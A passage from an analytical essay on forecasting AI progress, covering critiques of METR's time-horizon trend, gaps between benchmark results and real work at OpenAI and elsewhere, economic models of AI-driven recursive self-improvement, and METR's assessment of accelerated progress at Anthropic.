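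Moss also found that METR's 80% horizons could be about ten times too long. Two tasks that take people an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that Moss's were so short because many task lengths are researchers' estimates, and errors in those estimates make tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do. On Moss's figures, using randomly picked tasks delays the projected date of a one-month 80% horizon by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

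### Uncertain points and a steady slope

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how much Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon depends on the choices behind it. Fitting other reasonable curves to the success rate lowers the figure by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them. METR considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, since about 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours.

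A 40% cut is about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress at the recent pace. Possible errors matter more when they affect new models more than old ones, because they then change the slope. The time one person takes often misstates a task's length by a factor of two or three. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the measured horizons of the models near the top of the range. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

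In November, ErnestScribbler found that the slope of METR's trend line was much steadier than the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole line on a log scale without changing its slope. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

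These checks make it hard to dismiss the past trend as a product of METR's statistics. They are much weaker evidence about its future, since Moss's four curves also give similar values for the past.

### How long a trend should last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but argues that people tend to announce the end of a trend too early. The airspeed record did level off. It rose through several generations of engines and stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. But the UN kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling, and official forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to stall. The paper by Ge and colleagues is first on his list of premature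 predictions.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. For anyone who can't, he recommends Lindy's law, by which a trend should last about as long again as it has lasted already. He illustrates it with geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be a remarkable coincidence to arrive in the hour before the next eruption. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely. For a trend that has lasted *a* years, the rule gives

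chance of a change within *t* years = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so *a*, its age in years, is seven. The median time until a change is then another seven years, and the chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed, which for METR's trend was around 2024, when it sped up. The table compares the two starting dates, beginning from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every four months.

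| Target horizon | Time needed | Chance of a change first, counting from 2019 | Counting from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 8 months | 8% | 19% |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 23 months | 20% | 39% |
| 125 working years | 50 months | 35% | 59% |

Even with the later date, the rule implies that AI will probably be able to do month-long software tasks on schedule. It gives much less support to forecasts that depend on the trend continuing for another four years. The trend could also change by speeding up. In early 2024, when the trend was five years old, the rule would have given a 17% chance of a change within a year, and the trend then accelerated.

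The rule's prediction also depends on whether one measures a trend's age in years or in dollars spent. If money keeps AI progress going, the trend might last until total spending has doubled. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate the rule gives a median remaining life of less than seven months. Anyone who had measured in dollars since 2020 would have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that the trend was about to end. That is a good reason to prefer years, but it relies on experience, and the rule was supposed to work for people who know nothing about the trend.

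Alexander's list of mistakes also includes people who predicted the end of a trend too early but nobody who predicted it too late, so it can't show which error is more common. Lindy's law always fails just before a trend ends. For example, it would have predicted decades more growth in the airspeed record during the last years the record was rising.

These objections do not undermine his main demand, which is that anyone who says AI will stop short of a particular level should explain what will stop it and roughly when. People who argue from rising costs at least try to do this. Ge and colleagues proposed a mechanism, the exhaustion of reasoning as a technology, but they inferred its date from the curve and had no separate evidence that gains from reasoning were running out.

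### A scale without equal units

All of these arguments assume that the horizon is a sensible scale for detecting a bend in AI progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any such scale exists for AI ability. We can say that something is speeding up or slowing down only if its units mean the same amount everywhere on the scale, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but it would be silly to call them 50% better.

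Lewis shows that treating hours as equal units of ability gives odd results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so a minor new version would count as a greater advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms removes this oddity, but it also turns the exponential curve into a straight line. In METR's data, the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the percentage of tasks a model completes, and the horizon doubles about every six percentage points. The same results can therefore appear as steady improvement on a test or as exponential growth in task length.

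One possible reason is that the time people need rises exponentially with how hard they find a task. A child who hasn't learned the times tables, an educated adult and a mathematician may differ enormously in how long a problem takes them, but few people would say their abilities differ by the same factor. If so, the exponential partly reflects how people's working time increases with difficulty. Lewis accepts that someone could equally insist that time is the true measure and that our intuitions understate the differences.

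The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem, because its units depend on the S-shaped curve it assumes for every benchmark. Lewis notes that a clipped straight line fits the scores almost exactly as well.

Lewis also questions the acceleration in 2024, which both measures show. METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the best models moved from the short set to the longer one at about that time. Suppose a longer task consists of 20 short steps, all of which must succeed. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on short tasks rises by five points, but its score on the long task rises from 12% to 36%, so steady progress would look like a sudden acceleration. Epoch AI's index may have a similar fault, because benchmarks introduced in 2024 or later separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks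 do. WeirdML, a benchmark that separates them less sharply, showed no acceleration.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could have produced the same pattern. If the explanation is correct, the faster pace wouldn't show that AI research had sped up, but it may still be the right one to extrapolate for long tasks, because horizons grow that fast in that part of the range.

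The October study by Fithian and Drew Nguyen shows directly how the units vary. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, but instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, they fitted a flexible curve called a spline. The fitted curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat, meaning that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. This explains why some tenfold increases in the horizon are so much easier than others. The spline did better than the straight line at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting, on all 12 measures they used.

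Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute the exponential trend. They estimated each AI's ability without converting it to human time, then stretched the scale to match METR's chart. The resulting points almost coincided with METR's horizons. METR's line may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are unreliable.

The result matters most beyond 30 hours, where the data end. If the curve has another flat stretch there, horizons could jump from a week to several months with little improvement in the AI. If the curve turns steep, horizons could stall while ability rises as fast as before, and the chart would bend just as it would at the top of an S-curve.

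Relabelling the axis doesn't change the date when an AI first completes half of a given set of month-long tasks. A forecast of that date can be right or wrong whether or not ability is "really" growing exponentially, but checking it requires month-long tasks and reliable data on how long they take people. METR added much longer tasks in November, with estimates of how long they take people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report on the update, describes the models' abilities as getting harder to measure.

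## Whether test results carry over to real work

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's time-horizon paper, thinks people often conclude more from it than the evidence supports. In January 2026 he published a list of its limitations through METR. He stands by the trend, but many of his warnings concern the difference between the tests and ordinary work. In November, new figures on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google let outsiders estimate that difference.

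### What the tests leave out

METR's tasks involve no other people, but Kwa points out that most projects that take people months involve several. It's therefore unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or could do the whole job alone.

Automatic marking also tends to inflate models' scores, because models practise heavily on automatically marked problems during reinforcement learning. Kwa says that to avoid overstating ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do. When METR scored agents' work as a whole instead of with automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. Code can pass every test and still be too untidy to maintain. Kwa and colleagues had also found much lower performance on "messier", less structured tasks.

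Time horizons differ even more between kinds of work. METR found that they were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where a model works from what is on the screen. Poor perception is one reason for this gap. If the gap were still as large, a model with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour in visual computer use. The gap may have shrunk, since scores on the computer-use test OSWorld nearly tripled during 2025. Kwa estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

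How long a task takes isn't always a good guide to its difficulty either. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and how often a model succeeded at it, although better-paid jobs should usually take longer. Kwa doesn't know why. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether hours can serve as a common unit for problems as different as digging a canal across Mexico, discovering the laws of electromagnetism and persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war.

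### Reliability and task length

According to Kwa, some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Suppose an unnoticed mistake costs 50 times as much as doing the task by hand. Using an AI without checking its work then saves money only if the AI fails less than once in 50 attempts.

On METR's fitted curve with a slope β of 1, the odds of success equal the 50% horizon divided by the task's length. An AI with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 2.5-hour tasks (odds of four to one), but reaches 99% only on tasks of about six minutes.

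Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. For a task of length *t* and a 50% horizon *h*,

probability of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The table compares the two for a ten-hour horizon.

| Success rate | METR's curve with β = 1 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2.5 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 67 minutes | 91 minutes |
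| 98% | 12 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |

The models give fairly similar results for reliable work but not for very long tasks. On a 100-hour task, METR's curve gives a 9% chance of success and a constant failure rate gives 0.1%. The measurements fit METR's curve better. A constant failure rate would make 80% horizons about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and mixing easy and hard ones makes the average success rate fall more gradually as tasks get longer.

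In both models, the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one. METR expects the same of real horizons, since its trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Kwa explains, METR fits a single curve with two parameters to each AI model's results, so the 80% figure isn't an independent measurement. Doing better on very long tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

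Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths to measure 99% horizons directly. In January, METR had only 228 tasks in total (METR, 2026). The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### METR's November update

The January task set also had too few long tasks to measure the newest models well, with only 31 that took people eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November 20 update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year, compared with about sevenfold at the pace METR gave in January.

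Kinniment and colleagues wanted evidence on how far AI could speed up AI research, so the update also tested judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal puts the overall result less starkly, saying that no model "cleared the bar" on work that depends on judgement. This pass mark does not show how close the models came to passing, because a design that needed one more revision counts the same as a hopeless one.

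The result fits what METR (2026) saw in June when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 before release. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that none of the public models METR had evaluated had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

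Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the normal-technology argument, welcomed the more creative tests in the November update and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. The tests support his view that such work lags behind, but they don't show how fast the models are catching up. Measuring that would require running the same judgement tasks on several generations of models.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

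OpenAI's staff give AI agents real research tasks every day, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents complete them without human help. The table gives the estimates for two task lengths, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
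| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so in this range, the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Progress was fast, from a low base. Going by METR's tests, a model with a 40-hour horizon should almost always complete a three-hour task, yet OpenAI's agents failed or needed help on more than half of them.

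Success also depended on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring a training run mostly means watching for known signs of trouble. Code that runs models for users has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, so writing it probably takes more knowledge of that system.

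An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can still be useful. Suppose a failed attempt is worthless, and checking an attempt takes 10% as long as doing the task by hand. Delegating every task then takes 10% of the manual time for checking and 54% for redoing the failures, which saves 36%. More generally, delegation saves time if the percentage of manual time spent on checking is lower than the agent's success rate. This calculation leaves out the cost of running agents, which Udinmwen puts at up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

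OpenAI's measure is strict in that the agent gets no credit if a person steps in. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. The agent might have finished some of these tasks alone, but more slowly. In METR's tests nobody is there to step in, so an agent that wastes an hour and then recovers can still pass.

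### Naam's comparison

Naam converted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of the models OpenAI and Google were using into METR-style time horizons, then divided these by the horizons he estimated from the companies' own data. At 80% success, the ratios were 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

Naam also estimated that the best model available on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The converted ECI scores correspond to a little over six hours at each company.

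Fitting METR's curve to the two October success rates gives a rough check on the OpenAI figure. If tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a log scale) roughly represent the two groups, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is fairly close to Naam's 12 minutes, but it is less certain than the 50% figure because it is well below the length of the shortest task in the table.

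ECI wasn't designed to predict time horizons, but the comparison also works without it. METR's tests put the 50% horizon of the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours. If their 80% horizon is a fifth of that, it is eight hours, or about 30 times the 16 minutes estimated from OpenAI's data. The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours estimated from ECI is more doubtful, because at the same one-to-five ratio it would mean a 50% horizon of about 133 hours, more than three times what METR later measured. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore probably too high, while those of 33 and 41 look about right.

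Researchers sometimes delegate tasks that nobody could complete, because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment doesn't work. If a fifth of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80%. Dividing each success rate by the share of tasks that are possible corrects for this. With a fifth impossible, OpenAI's 46% becomes 57.5%, and the 80% horizon rises from 16 minutes to 44. That would reduce a 30-fold gap to 11-fold.

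People choose which tasks to delegate to agents, and this can distort the agents' measured success rates in either direction. Agents look better than they are if people keep the hardest work for themselves, while progress looks slower than it is if people delegate harder tasks as agents improve. For example, suppose half of the delegated tasks are monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and half are serving code, with a 25% success rate. The average is 52%. If serving code grows to 70% of the tasks, the average falls to 41%, even though the agents are as good as before.

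The largest correction may be for how familiar people are with the work. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on METR's code. OpenAI's estimates may instead reflect the time its own researchers would need. If so, a task that OpenAI estimates at two hours might count as 10 to 36 hours in METR's tests, and this alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. This correction is only a rough guide, because it comes from a small experiment outside OpenAI.

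Anthropic's agents might do much better than OpenAI's, but Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. A lead at Anthropic couldn't explain the gap at OpenAI, because both sides of Naam's comparison concern OpenAI's own models. Anthropic would also need a lead of five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace, to have closed a 33-fold gap. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Naam criticises Anthropic for this and wants AI companies to compete on openness.

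Even if these objections are right, OpenAI's agents still need help with about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they get, which matters to an employer. But Naam goes too far in saying the figures show that METR's chart is wrong, because impossible tasks and differences in familiarity could together account for most or all of the 33-fold ratio. His criticism is much stronger against forecasts that treat METR's hours as hours of staff time.

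### How workers rate AI's output

Figures from AI companies cover a narrow set of jobs, but Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied much more of the economy in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took 6,648 tasks from the US government's list of what people do in each occupation and turned them into about 12,000 concrete examples. They gave these to 41 language models, and people with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

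Across all the models, 60% of answers were good enough to use as they were. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The share of usable answers ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the written part of the job. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' share of usable answers rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

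Task length made little difference. The fitted curve gives a 63% chance of a usable answer for one-hour tasks and 53% for 40-hour tasks. On METR's curve, a model that passes 63% of one-hour tasks would pass only a small fraction of 40-hour ones. Mertens and colleagues link the slope to how many steps depend on earlier ones. A program fails if one essential part is wrong, but a long report may take a week mainly because there is so much to write. Raters may also miss faults in a long answer that would show up in use.

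With such a flat curve, time horizons become almost meaningless. The same fit gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. Mertens and colleagues also found that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even faster than in METR's tests. That is about 22-fold growth per year, yet the success rate rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. Both figures describe the same progress, because when length hardly affects success, a small rise in the success rate is equivalent to a huge increase in length.

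The success rate is therefore a better guide to automation here. Mertens and colleagues found that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, a failure rate of 30% in 2025 would fall to 2%, the level Kwa mentions for demanding work, between 2034 and 2036. The researchers project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 at minimally sufficient quality, depending on task length. They treat these projections as an upper bound because they assume that progress doesn't slow.

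The ratings probably overstate how much of a job AI can do. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which left out most physical work and anything else AI couldn't help with. Each example came with written instructions, so someone had already worked out what to do, and nobody had to rely on the answers. Still, the study is good evidence that AI is useful for office work far beyond programming, and that it has improved gradually across many tasks instead of suddenly taking over a few.

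### A constant or a growing gap

The gap's effect on long-range forecasts depends on whether it stays the same size. If real-world horizons are always 33 times shorter than test horizons but grow just as fast, AI reaches any given level in real work five doublings later. The delay is 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and just under three years if they double every seven. A forecast of full automation would be too early, but its reasoning could still be sound. If real-world horizons grow more slowly, the delay keeps lengthening and the test trend becomes less and less useful for predicting when jobs will change.

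Naam argues that the gap is growing quickly. He found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. At first, OpenAI's figures for March and October seem to show a similar pattern. When METR's curve is fitted to each month's figures, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 19 months.

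But the slow growth at 80% could come from impossible tasks, which affect high success rates most. As agents improve, a larger share of their remaining failures comes from tasks that nobody could have done. The table shows the same calculation with success rates corrected for different shares of impossible tasks.

| Share of tasks nobody could do | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time at 80% | Doubling time at 50% |
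|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 5.0 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | 3.9 months |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as in METR's tests. The gap at 80% would still have widened, but far more slowly than in the raw figures. These estimates come from two groups of tasks in two different months, and the mix of tasks may have changed in between. They are too rough to establish that the gap is constant, but this one plausible correction could remove most of the apparent widening.

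Evidence from other kinds of work is also mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, with horizons at very different levels, which is consistent with a constant gap. However, Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. If progress on other work didn't also speed up, the gap for that work has been growing since 2024. This matters most for the faster forecasts, which extrapolate from the pace after the acceleration.

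Even if the gap stays constant, people's share of the work may not fall as fast as horizons grow. METR's Kwa notes that if an AI needs half as many interventions, each one will probably take a person longer, because the remaining failures are more complicated. Suppose an agent on a large project needs help ten times, for half an hour each time. If a better model needs help five times, for 50 minutes each time, human time falls only from five hours to a little over four. How fast AI can take over its own development, for instance, depends on those hours as well as on the agents' horizons.

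The dates for real work are therefore very uncertain. If OpenAI's 80% horizon kept doubling every 19 months from 16 minutes, its agents would reach month-long tasks at that success rate in early 2041. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the horizon corrected for them would reach month-long tasks in autumn 2030. The difference of more than ten years comes entirely from the assumption about how many of the failed tasks were possible.

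## Whether AI research done by AI can offset diminishing returns

All of these dates assume that AI keeps improving at roughly its past pace. That pace came from rapid growth in research staff and computing power, and neither can multiply indefinitely. But AI now does part of the research that produces better AI. If better AI speeds up that research enough, progress could accelerate when diminishing returns would otherwise slow it. People call this loop recursive self-improvement.

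If AI research done by AI creates a strong feedback loop, much of the case against extrapolation would weaken. A trend that seemed likely to slow around 2030 might accelerate instead, and developers would close even a 33-fold gap between tests and real work much sooner. A weak loop would speed up progress somewhat, but limits on chips, data and money would remain. The strength of the loop depends on how much extra research a better AI can do and how much harder each further improvement is to find.

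### Growth when ideas get harder to find

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones, the co-author of the weak-links study, published in 1995:

*g* = *δR*^*λ* *A*^−*β*

*A* is the current level of technology, for example how efficiently algorithms use compute, and *g* is its growth rate. *R* is research input and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, the growth rate produced by the same researchers halves each time *A* doubles.

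For *g* to stay constant, *R*^*λ* has to grow exactly as fast as *A*^*β*. That gives a way to measure the two exponents together:

*λ*/*β* = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *R*

If a field has to increase its research input by 30% a year to sustain progress of 10% a year, *λ*/*β* is one third. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research to sustain steady progress.

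If AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the labour it supplies, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that *g* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), so *g* rises with *A* only if *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. The table assumes that *λ* is 0.5 and that the first doubling of *A* takes a year.

| *λ*/*β* | Time for each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings | All doublings, including the first five |
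|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | twice as long | 31 years | never finish |
| 1 | the same | 5 years | never finish |
| 1.25 | 7% less | 4.4 years | 15 years |
| 2 | 16% less | 3.6 years | 6.3 years |

At one third, the feedback loop weakens over time. The extra research done by AI still helps, because with a fixed research staff and no AI each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, but it doesn't make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

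AI software seems much closer to the threshold than that example. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists earlier estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the language model estimate, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, is clearly above 1.

When the ratio is above 1, the model implies that something becomes infinite, which nobody expects to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this would require the time for one trip around the loop to shrink towards zero. Developers have to train each new AI before it can help build the next one. If training always takes at least three months, there can be at most four generations a year. Each generation could still bring a larger gain than the last, so progress could be faster than exponential but remain finite.

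### Cheaper AI and AI that can do more

The standard model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research a given amount of compute supplies on tasks AI can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all).

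AI research done by AI can sustain itself only if AI both gets cheaper and learns new tasks, and the slower of these improvements sets the pace in the long run. If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that still need people hold research back, just as weak links hold back an economy. Developers gain no extra labour if AI only learns new tasks, because they have to spread the same chips over more work.

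Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind, which has to exceed 1 to offset diminishing returns. For efficiency, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. The central estimates of these continuous rates are 0.92 and 0.86 per year, so efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 1.07.

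Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from better algorithms, and gets a return on capability of 3.45.

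| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of a self-sustaining loop and puts more weight on the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations.

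Efficiency is also the input researchers disagree about most. The price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test implies a 3.2-fold gain per year. Counting only algorithmic improvements that work equally well at every scale gives a gain of about 9% per year. The loop sustained itself in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

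The capability estimate, that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates 60% of the remaining work, looks too high. METR's longest measured horizon rose from about five hours in January 2026 to about 40 in November, which is three doublings. At 60% per doubling, AI would have taken over 93% of the research that still needed people in January. Yet in October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. With Tadepalli's other figures, the return stays above 1 as long as each doubling automates at least 23% of the remaining work, but METR's tasks may be so unlike real research that even 23% is too high.

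The efficiency estimate has almost no room for error. It counts only staff as a research input, although developers also need chips to test ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Giving chips the same weight as staff would cut the return from 1.07 to 0.9. However, Tadepalli notes that the model leaves out AI with better research judgment than any person, which could strengthen the loop.

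### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates the loop's present strength in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation has three steps:

1. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and research input have both been growing about threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research productivity, which takes about 15% per point.
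3. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came into use.

On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. The paper calls the calculation very rough and says the gain per point has been increasing. The result is also sensitive to the return to research. With a return of 1.89, which others have estimated for language models, the same 9% would give the loop about 110% of the strength it needs.

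In September, Naam (2026) calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He links his chart of the loop's strength to the model in the same economics paper. If his other inputs match the paper's, his calculation implies that each point on the index adds only 1.5% to 3% to research productivity, rather than 9%.

Naam's reasons are that real research is harder than benchmarks, that the impressive figures companies report for AI's help translate into much smaller gains in progress, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He also relies on OpenAI's figures for its own agents. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. He accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and says the debate needs better data.

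### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal records on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

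The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the earlier scores were too low, the 1.9 estimate overstates the acceleration.

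The evidence also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the released models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, saying the details could help competitors. Even the full evidence may not be conclusive, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

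Small differences matter here because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", set at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of that document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

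The assessment doesn't show that AI can run the research by itself. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public also has to take this claim largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

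### Whether Naam and METR disagree

METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving, while Naam estimated whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI could keep progress accelerating by itself. Even if the loop is too weak to do so, progress can speed up as long as staff and computing power keep growing.

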